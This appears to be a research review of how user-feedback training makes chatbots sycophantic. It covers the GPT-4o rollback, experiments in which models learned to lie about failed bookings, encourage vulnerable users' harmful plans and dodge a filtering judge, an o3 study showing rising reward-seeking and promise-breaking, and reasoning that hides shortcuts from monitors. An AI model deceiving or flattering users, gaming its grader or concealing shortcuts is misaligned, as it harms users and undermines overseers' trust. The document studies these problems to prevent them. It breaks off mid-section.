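A few of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the published guidelines for its models discourage it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the process.

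Although the testers were uneasy about the update, OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were the closest thing it had to a held-out measure of how the model treated people, since nobody had trained the model to please the testers.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The same users who reward flattery with a thumbs-up can evidently also complain about it, at least when enough of them see it and have a way to explain what they dislike.

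OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and give direct feedback.

### What OpenAI has said about long-term satisfaction

In its first statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

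OpenAI returned to the subject in August 2025 in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. By then it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It wrote that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications, described a balance between what people say they want in the moment and what they want from AI over time.

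OpenAI does not explain in any of these statements how it measures long-term satisfaction. It does not say what it asks users, how long it waits before asking, how much weight it gives the answers, or whether it uses them in the reward signal or only to inform decisions about releases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new system would have prevented the April update.

OpenAI names only one long-term measure, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes it as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is often right, but a student who can no longer start an essay without ChatGPT also comes back every day.

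### Instant ratings and delayed surveys

Most surveys that shape video feeds are nearly as immediate as a thumbs rating. They share its main weakness, which is that people answer before they know the consequences. Yet no published test of a survey-trained feed describes anything like the GPT-4o update. One reason may be that a feed can only choose among videos that other people have made, usually for a wide audience, while a chatbot writes each reply for the person who will rate it. A feed can learn that someone enjoys praise, but it can't make a video praising that person's business plan.

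Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that sycophancy is more likely when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who has described their side of a quarrel has a stake in the reply that a hired rater would not have. Platforms also pick survey recipients at random, while thumbs ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

An instant rating thus fails by giving a clear signal in the wrong direction. Training can follow that signal quickly because each rating is tied to a particular response or conversation.

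A delayed survey is more likely to record regret, but developers can't tell from it which replies to discourage, or whether any of them mattered. Someone who reports after a month that they feel worse may have had a hundred conversations with the chatbot in that time, and may also have been ill or argued with their landlord. People also forget more of what happened as the delay gets longer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where participants from one platform suggested surveying users about a whole session, as a compromise between asking about single posts and asking about broad attitudes or wellbeing. Some platforms ask about the last session when a person next opens the app, by which time they can still remember it but have had time to regret it. But only people who come back can answer, so these surveys miss any session that drove someone away for good.

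Delayed surveys give a weak signal, which matters most when an update harms only a few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a survey needs about 6,300 people in each group. If an update made one user in a hundred worse off by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, and the survey would need more than 600,000 people in each group for the same chance of detecting it. The problems with the GPT-4o update were obvious within days. A slower harm to a small group would probably not produce a significant change in a delayed survey, and a company could easily mistake that result for evidence that the update was harmless.

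## Experiments that train a model on gameable feedback

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot using only ratings from simulated users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means.

### The training loop

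In each round of training, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and a second language model predicted how each user would rate the replies, from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then adjusted the chatbot to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, and started the next round with the new version.

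Williams and colleagues trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single ratings and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. This suits real products, where most feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply. They would have preferred the simulated users to give these ratings directly, but language models were very bad at giving them as sparingly as people do.

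Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the highest-rated version, since a company would probably release that one.

### Four kinds of conversation

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, so the chatbot never met the same one twice. They covered four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
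|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim the booking had worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
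| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot mostly behaved well, apart from some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. GPT-4o-mini scored the therapy conversations for harm, and the researchers counted those above the midpoint of its scale as harmful. On the most dangerous topics, the share of conversations with gameable users that counted as harmful rose to 100%. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model, also became much more harmful when trained in the same way.

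Simulated users have no wellbeing to measure, so the researchers used the judge's harm scores as a proxy. For advice on actions, they instead counted how often the simulated user took the risky action. Ratings and harm rose together, as they can in the worked example of a company that trains on reported wellbeing.

In the booking conversations, the chatbot raised its ratings by making users falsely believe they had a ticket. A real traveller would find out at the airport, but the training used only ratings from the conversation itself. In the therapy conversations, the simulated users already wanted encouragement, so the chatbot learned to supply it and didn't need to change their minds. None of the settings tests whether a chatbot can gradually change the standards by which people judge their lives. Williams and colleagues did try training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training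 was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm compared with training on one or two turns.

### When one user in fifty is gameable

Every user in the first therapy experiments rewarded harmful encouragement, which Williams and colleagues accept is unrealistic. They therefore mixed gameable users with others who rated sound advice higher. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

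Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

A hypothetical example shows why a chatbot trained on ratings can get the highest average by encouraging only gameable users. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, sound advice for everyone averages 7.90 and encouragement for everyone averages 2.14. Encouraging the gameable users and giving everyone else sound advice averages 8.02. A company whose chatbot switched from sound advice for everyone to this policy would see its average rating rise by 0.12 points, with no sign that 2% of users were now getting dangerous advice.

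Training on the extremes also gives a small group disproportionate influence. If the 2% give sound advice the lowest ratings, their conversations make up almost a third of the sixteenth of conversations labeled thumbs-down. Real thumbs ratings may have a similar effect if people who feel strongly are the most likely to leave them.

In further experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users gameable and varied the clues that identified them. In one version, the notes gave no sign that anyone was gullible, but gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

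In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. So when a chatbot has little information to tell users apart, it also harms some people who would never have rewarded the harmful behavior.

### How much the simulation assumed

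One objection is that the researchers created users who reward bad behaviour and then found that a chatbot trained to please them behaves badly. The instructions behind the ratings support this objection. According to them, a gameable user in a conversation about overspending "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and a user making a booking doesn't like errors. The researchers also told the chatbot in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned it.

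Williams and colleagues concede much of this, including that real booking tools don't fail every time and that risky actions don't reliably lead to good experiences. They did not use real users, because repeatedly releasing such chatbots to the public would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and do not estimate how often it would.

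But the instructions did not guarantee all of the results. The researchers had expected safety training to be harder to overcome, because the chatbot could discover better-rated replies only through random variation in what it wrote. They were also surprised by how poorly their countermeasures worked.

The 2% result weakens the objection because it shows that only a few people need to reward bad advice, and it seems likely that some people who want to gamble would prefer a chatbot that approves. But the chatbot must still be able to identify those users. With the invented ratings above, encouragement earns a better rating on average only if the chance that a user is gameable is above 50%. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among the rest. The simulated users came with notes that supplied such clues. Real users seldom say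 that they are gullible, although a chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have enough evidence to tell.

The simulated users also rated every reply consistently, whereas most real users rarely rate anything. If users rate one message in a thousand, about as often as they gave hearts in Meta's chatbot, a million messages would include about 20 ratings from the 2% of users who are gameable. A small company's training might never pick up that signal. A product with a billion messages would have about 20,000 such ratings, which could be enough for training to pick up.

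There is also some evidence from real people. Wen et al. (2024), which Williams and colleagues cite, found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. Those raters were outside annotators, and a model usually has no information about them. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that users should be easier to game because they reveal so much about themselves. The GPT-4o update later provided evidence of flattery in a deployed product, but not of a model targeting a vulnerable minority.

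### Safety data and a judge that filters conversations

Mixing standard safety examples into every round of training did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. The examples taught the chatbot good behaviour in general, but harmful replies to particular users still received higher ratings.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple question about whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

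In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. For example, a reply that praises someone's honesty about wanting a drink might pass the filter and get a slightly better rating than a plain warning. Training would make such replies more common, and the next round would start with a more permissive chatbot.

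In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed many of the subtler attempts, even though it had access to error messages that users could not see and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

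This is a practical difficulty for any company that wants to penalise unwarranted reassurance. A penalty removes the behaviour that the judge can detect, but the ratings still reward any that it misses. The change from lying to nudging could even make the problem worse, because users eventually discover that they have no ticket but may never question why they decided to stay at home.

### What standard tests missed

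Williams and colleagues also ran three public tests on the trained models. The first measures whether a model changes its answer to a factual question when the user suggests a different one. The second measures whether a model's comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution are kinder when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third measures how often a model produces something toxic when it completes each of a set of sentences 25 times.

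Test scores often didn't change after training, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved the models' test scores but did little to make the therapy model less harmful.

The tests include no users who ask a therapist for permission to gamble, so a chatbot that misbehaves only with such users can easily pass. But the learned behaviour was not always so narrow. A model trained only to give advice on actions also lied about bookings, which suggests that the tests measured the wrong things. A company could test more effectively by checking conversations like the ones it trained on, especially those that earned unusually high ratings. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the conversations.

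Reading the chatbot's reasoning did not solve the problem either. The researchers asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasons before answering, although they had never trained it to do so. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In an extreme test, the notes described a user who was overly dependent on the chatbot and had never taken methamphetamine, and added that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. When he asked whether to take it, only one of 20 replies advised against it. The researchers call these justifications motivated reasoning, but they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

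### Models that follow what they believe is rewarded

The Llama chatbot could have learned to give well-rated replies without learning that they were being rated. A more capable model might instead learn to work out which answers are rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores them in training. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because both kinds of model behave well whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

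Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, describe a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

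The documents need to set the two preferences against each other, because a model that learned only that the grader liked a certain style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too. The researchers first tried the method on three models that they had deliberately trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

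They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the results changed comparatively little during training. The model had therefore become more responsive to the grader specifically, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

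In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers compared how often it did so under opposite beliefs about the grader, with OpenAI's leadership always preferring the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
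|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty earned reward. A company that tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest. Højmark and colleagues also found that teaching a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

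These experiments go beyond those of Williams and colleagues, whose Llama chatbot had to try flattering replies and receive good ratings before it learned to flatter. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader could change its behaviour as soon as it learned what the grader wanted. If such a model read that its developer now rewarded low scores on a reliance survey, it might start trying to influence users' answers before any training on the survey.

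That is an extrapolation, because the o3 versions were writing code for an automated grader and no person's answers were involved. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and note that a model might reason about graders in coding work but try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training given to released models. The results are good evidence that training can make a model prioritize its grader over its users, but they don't show that today's chatbots do this with wellbeing surveys.

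### Training on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can serve as a kind of report, since developers read it to learn whether the model is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning. Google analysed a small existing training run that did not contribute to Argon or any other production model.

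Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The problem had grown, but anyone who judged the run by how often the reasoning used such terms would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

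In a comparable Google run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure caused the model to mention shortcuts less, but the model might have taken more shortcuts even without the pressure.

These reports come from a model describing its own work rather than from users describing their lives. The episode resembles a reporting shift in a survey, but developers can change a model's reasoning directly by adjusting the model. They can't adjust users, so an assistant would have to change people's answers through what it tells them and does for them. People may resist that influence, notice it or forget it before the next survey. Google's figures therefore cannot be used to predict how far or how quickly training would shift what users report.

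## User ratings of Claude conversations that may weaken the user's judgement

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rewarded bad advice because the researchers had designed them to. Sharma and colleagues examined ratings from real users. They identified conversations with Claude that might weaken the user's judgement, then checked whether users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more or less often than others.

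### Potential and actualised disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues define situational disempowerment to include inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not a person's own, and actions that don't match their values, because each can lead people to do things they later regret. The definition depends on how a situation turns out, not on the person's skill or independence. Someone who leaves a decision to an adviser is therefore not disempowered if the result fits what they care about, while someone who works energetically towards goals that another person pressed on them is disempowered.

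A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could disempower someone. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about their own health, which creates potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

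Researchers scored each conversation's potential to weaken the user's judgement as none, mild, moderate or severe. If a user fears that their headaches mean a brain tumour, and Claude explains that tumours are a less common cause and recommends seeing a doctor, the potential for false beliefs is "none". It is "moderate" if Claude tells someone that their neighbour could well be spying on them through the television, and "severe" if it endorses a conspiracy theory over dozens of messages. Scores for value judgements rise as the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, and scores for actions rise as the user hands over personal decisions or has Claude write messages to a partner or relative.

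Disempowerment is "actualised" when the transcript contains signs that it took place. For a false belief, the user only has to state the belief clearly and link it to the conversation. For values and actions, the user must have followed Claude's lead and also have expressed regret or discomfort about doing so.

### Rates in 1.5 million conversations

The main sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as requests to fix code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the remaining 110,233. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

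| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actualised distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to weaken the user's judgement, compared with under 1% of those about software. The figures for distortion that actually occurred are probably too low, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never go back to say so.

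Claude rarely invented facts in the conversations that could distort users' beliefs. Most often it agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and the user then built on its agreement. Users also asked for moral verdicts and for messages they could send word for word. In its summary of the research, Anthropic stresses that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. Because these users were getting what they had asked for, high ratings are unsurprising.

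### How users rated the conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time and user-rated ones for longer. The researchers sampled 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about the same number from each full month. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, and this held for each of the three. They gave one much less often when there were signs that their values or actions had actually been distorted. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average.

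The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the period, especially after May 2025. This was partly because personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. New versions of Claude came out around May 2025, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or, as Claude improved, they may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of those they rated.

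### Why regret corrects some ratings

Suppose Claude writes an angry message for a woman to send to her sister, and she sends it. Within an hour, her sister has stopped speaking to her. The woman returns to the conversation, writes that the message didn't sound like her, and gives it a thumbs-down. She rates it low because she could see the result and connect it to what Claude wrote.

If Claude convinces a man that his colleagues are plotting against him, he will think Claude has helped him discover something important, and the more convincing Claude is, the more grateful he is likely to be. He may never learn that he is wrong, because he can interpret a friendly colleague as part of the plot. Most of the users with signs of actualised false beliefs continued to hold them, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships as a result.

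However, the contrast in ratings comes partly from the definitions. The researchers counted distorted values and actions as actualised only if the user expressed regret, and people who regret following a chatbot's advice tend to rate the conversation badly. If the woman had sent the message and never realised that it misrepresented her, her conversation would have counted only as having potential. The low ratings therefore don't show that people usually notice when they act against their values. Users who don't notice might rate those conversations as highly as the man rates his.

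The result for value judgements is also less certain than the other two. Sharma and colleagues found no actualised cases in the main sample and no genuine examples for checking the classifier, the model that scored the conversations. The low ratings in this category may therefore come from very few conversations, or from scoring mistakes.

Regret also has to come before the user gives feedback to affect the rating. The researchers analysed only the messages up to that point in each rated conversation. Someone who rates a draft positively, sends it and regrets it the next day is still counted as a satisfied user.

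For example, suppose 100 people send messages Claude wrote for them, and all of them later regret it. Ninety rate the conversation before anything goes wrong, and 77 of them give it a thumbs-up. The other ten come back to complain before they rate it, and only three give it a thumbs-up. So 80 of the 100 ratings are positive, about the same share as for all rated conversations. A company that trained on these ratings would have no reason to discourage such messages, even though everyone regretted sending them. Asking people again later could help, as the next section discusses.

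### What else could explain the high ratings

Sharma and colleagues did not test how the same users would have rated a franker reply. People who ask Claude about their relationships might give high ratings whatever it says, but the topic alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the researchers found it in every subject area. Even within one topic, though, a person who wants reassurance about a partner may rate replies differently from a person who wants to know how to file for divorce.

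Under the scoring instructions, a user's objections generally count as a sign of independent judgement and a reason for a lower score. Suppose Claude tells two people, without good grounds, that they have ADHD. One accepts this, so her conversation scores "moderate", and she gives it a thumbs-up. The other argues with Claude, so his conversation scores "none" or "mild", and he gives it a thumbs-down. Conversations with higher scores would then have better ratings even if users in general disliked overconfident diagnoses. The published analysis does not separate this effect from a real preference for higher-scoring conversations.

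Conversation length could have a similar effect. Many of the severe cases lasted dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and people who dislike how a conversation is going seldom continue that long.

The dates of the conversations can also explain a difference in ratings, but only a small one. The share of ratings that were positive rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Disempowerment potential was also rising, so conversations with moderate or severe potential came disproportionately from months when users rated conversations more highly in general. Even if these conversations all dated from June 2025 or later, when about 83% of ratings were positive, timing alone would put their positive share only three percentage points above the average for the whole period.

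People who rate conversations are also unusual. In November 2025, about 5% of rated conversations had mild potential for false beliefs, roughly three times the rate in the general sample a month later. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 people about the feedback buttons in ChatGPT. Of the 78 who gave a reason for not using them, 27 didn't know the option existed and 21 lacked the time or interest. These reasons have little to do with whether a conversation went well, which is mildly reassuring. But people who have never noticed the buttons may be less experienced with chatbots, and their conversations would be missing from the ratings.

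Sharma and colleagues also looked at whether a subject became more popular in the months when its conversations had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that people seek out such conversations, because there were only about 14 months of data, and any two quantities that rise steadily over that period will be strongly correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

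### How accurate the classifier was

To check the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, a person scored 50 conversations on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for related factors such as emotional attachment to Claude. The classifier gave the same score 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement on a subjective question, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure how often the classifier makes rare mistakes. It found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it scored, or 1%. If it wrongly labelled even 1% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes could account for nearly all of these cases. In a separate check, the first screening step also wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have scored moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

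Random mistakes by the classifier would make the two groups' ratings look more alike, so the real difference would be larger than the one the researchers found. But the mistakes may not be random. The classifier can't check whether someone's partner is manipulative, so it has to judge whether Claude sounded more certain than one side of the story could justify. The user may know much that isn't in the transcript, so some of the highly rated conversations with "distorted" beliefs may have reached the right conclusion.

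### The preference-model test

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, the usual source of rewards in training, favours disempowering replies. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

The researchers first had Claude write 3,600 conversations that each ended with an opening for a bad reply, such as a dubious claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do. They then instructed another model to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew disempowering replies from it.

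For each of the 360, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies without those instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, so this imitates training with little compute. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the replies kept would rise as N grew.

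The share hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated one preference model that always chose a disempowering reply when there was one, and another that always avoided such replies. The second could nearly always have found a reply that wasn't disempowering if the replies were varied enough. Even if four out of five replies to a prompt were disempowering, the chance that all 32 would be is below one in a thousand, assuming the replies are independent. The real preference model therefore probably had better replies to choose from but did not consistently choose them.

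This result is more encouraging than the ratings, since the preference model did not clearly reward disempowerment. It also avoids the problem with users' objections, because the judge scored each reply before any user could respond. But training with this preference model would probably leave disempowering replies about as common as before.

The flat result could also hide real preferences. The preference model might penalise conspiracy theories and reward bossy advice, and the two could cancel out in the average. Sharma and colleagues also found that the judge sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference. If some verdicts were effectively random, no preference model could have changed the share of disempowering replies much.

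### When people want to be told what to do

Some of the replies that were counted as disempowering look harmless. In one example, a parent whose three-year-old is having a tantrum asks whether to stick to the family's limit on television. Both replies advise keeping the limit and suggest similar things to say. One gives firm instructions, and the preference model scores it 1.25. The other adds that the parent knows their own child best and asks how things are going, and it scores 0.56. With a gap of this size, people would be expected to prefer the firm reply about two times in three, by the standard formula. In another example, an overwhelmed person who has not eaten by 1 p.m. asks Claude to decide what they should do first. The preference model gives a higher score to the reply that orders them to stop and eat.

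A high rating for a conversation with disempowerment potential may be correct, as a patient's high rating of a good doctor would be. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and their definition of disempowerment does not treat deference as a harm. In the main sample, about one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs showed signs that the user had adopted one. For actions, about one in fifty showed signs of regret. The true shares are probably higher, but there is no reason to assume that most of these conversations did harm.

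A developer can't tell from a rating alone whether a conversation weakened the user's judgement. People may like firm instructions, whether about lunch or about leaving a partner, because they no longer have to decide for themselves. But when the advice is about leaving a partner, Claude has heard only one side, and the person may not find out for years whether the advice was good.

### Replies and later studies

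Users gave a more favourable account in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), for which Google's Jigsaw unit and others interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. These users consistently linked their continued use to perceived gains in their own agency, which often mattered more to them than doubts about the chatbot's accuracy. This doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues, who found no severe potential in the great majority of conversations, and many of the 51 may well have gained agency. But the man who believes in his colleagues' plot would probably also say that Claude had made him more capable, so such reports can't show who has gained and who has been misled.

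*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes education as a remedy and matches a set of aims for teaching people about AI to the kinds of disempowerment in Sharma and colleagues' study. The match is closest for distorted beliefs, values and actions, and weaker for emotional attachment and reliance. Its author made the comparison after reading the study and warns that this makes it easy to see connections that aren't there. The paper proposes what to teach but offers no evidence that the teaching works.

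The most substantial follow-up, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% against 9%). Objecting therefore does not always protect the user, although the scoring instructions in the earlier study tended to assume that it does. An objection can also show Claude which answer the user would prefer.

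To reduce the problem, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the ways people push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's published principles for Claude's behaviour. The reward in this part of the training therefore did not depend on whether users liked the replies. Anthropic still used thumbs feedback for testing. It took rated conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them.

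Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other kinds of personal guidance. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because it changed many other things between the two versions. The test measured only what Claude wrote, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what people did afterwards. Anthropic suggests interviewing users after they receive guidance.

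## Ways to check or replace user reports in training and evaluation

A company can keep asking users how they are while guarding against errors in their answers. Each method below removes some errors but leaves others. Each would also give the model new ways to score well without improving users' wellbeing if the company used it as a reward.

### Pairing surveys with logs

The simplest check is to link each person's survey answers to their usage log. The log replaces their estimate of how much they use the assistant, which removes memory errors, and the survey covers what the log can't show, such as whether they mind using it that much. The company can also check for errors that depend on mood by comparing whether unhappy users overstate their use more than others do. Logs contain errors too, but a chatbot company has a record of every message people send to its product.

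Minutes of use and message counts are poor measures of reliance. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) learned more by recording what students did with a chatbot's replies. They logged the chats, copying and code edits of 79 college students who were building a to-do list application in a web programming course. They classed each request for help as passive ("give me the code"), active (a question about a specific problem) or constructive (such as a request for a hint instead of a solution). They classed how students used the replies in a similar way, from pasting them unchanged to experimenting with them.

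The most reliant combination, a passive request followed by passive use, made up 44% of the exchanges. Language models could detect passive requests and passive use fairly well, so a company could apply the method to far more people. In the survey, students also said they found it hard to work out what they didn't know and to fit the chatbot's code into their own, which a log of copying would not show.

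A chatbot trained to reduce copying could easily game this measure. Jin and colleagues count changing the variable names in the chatbot's code as active use, so the chatbot could supply complete answers with awkward names for students to fix. If the company rewarded shorter sessions instead, the chatbot could write the whole essay in its first reply.

### Short surveys during daily life

In experience sampling, a company would send users one or two questions at random moments over several days, such as "How do you feel right now?" Users have almost nothing to recall, and averaging their answers reduces random error. If one rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten has a reliability of about 0.87 by the Spearman-Brown formula, provided the errors in the ratings are unrelated.

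Evidence from phone studies is encouraging but mixed. Adolescents' momentary reports of social media use predicted other outcomes about as well as logs of that use did, but parents' reports may have reflected their mood. Asking often also doesn't correct for response shift, because a person whose standards have fallen applies the lower standard every time.

If the company trains on the answers, the timing of the questions affects what the training rewards. Suppose someone chats for one of their 16 waking hours and feels two points better while chatting, but no better afterwards. If the questions appear only inside the app, average mood seems to rise by two points. If they appear at random times throughout the waking day, it rises by 0.125. Random timing greatly weakens the incentive to provide brief comfort, but it creates an incentive to take up more of the user's day. If the person chats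 for five hours instead of one, their average rises by another half a point, regardless of what they gave up to do it.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters an outcome before they rate the advice. A language model simulates the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and could hurt people.

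In the main experiment, a chatbot advised a simulated shopper who was choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. The shopper's true gain was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

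When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, the ratings rose steadily while the shoppers' true gain fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when neither did. When shoppers rated the chatbot after learning whether the purchase met their requirement, ratings and true gain rose together. The researchers found a similar contrast for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

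They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the conversation both before and after learning the outcome:

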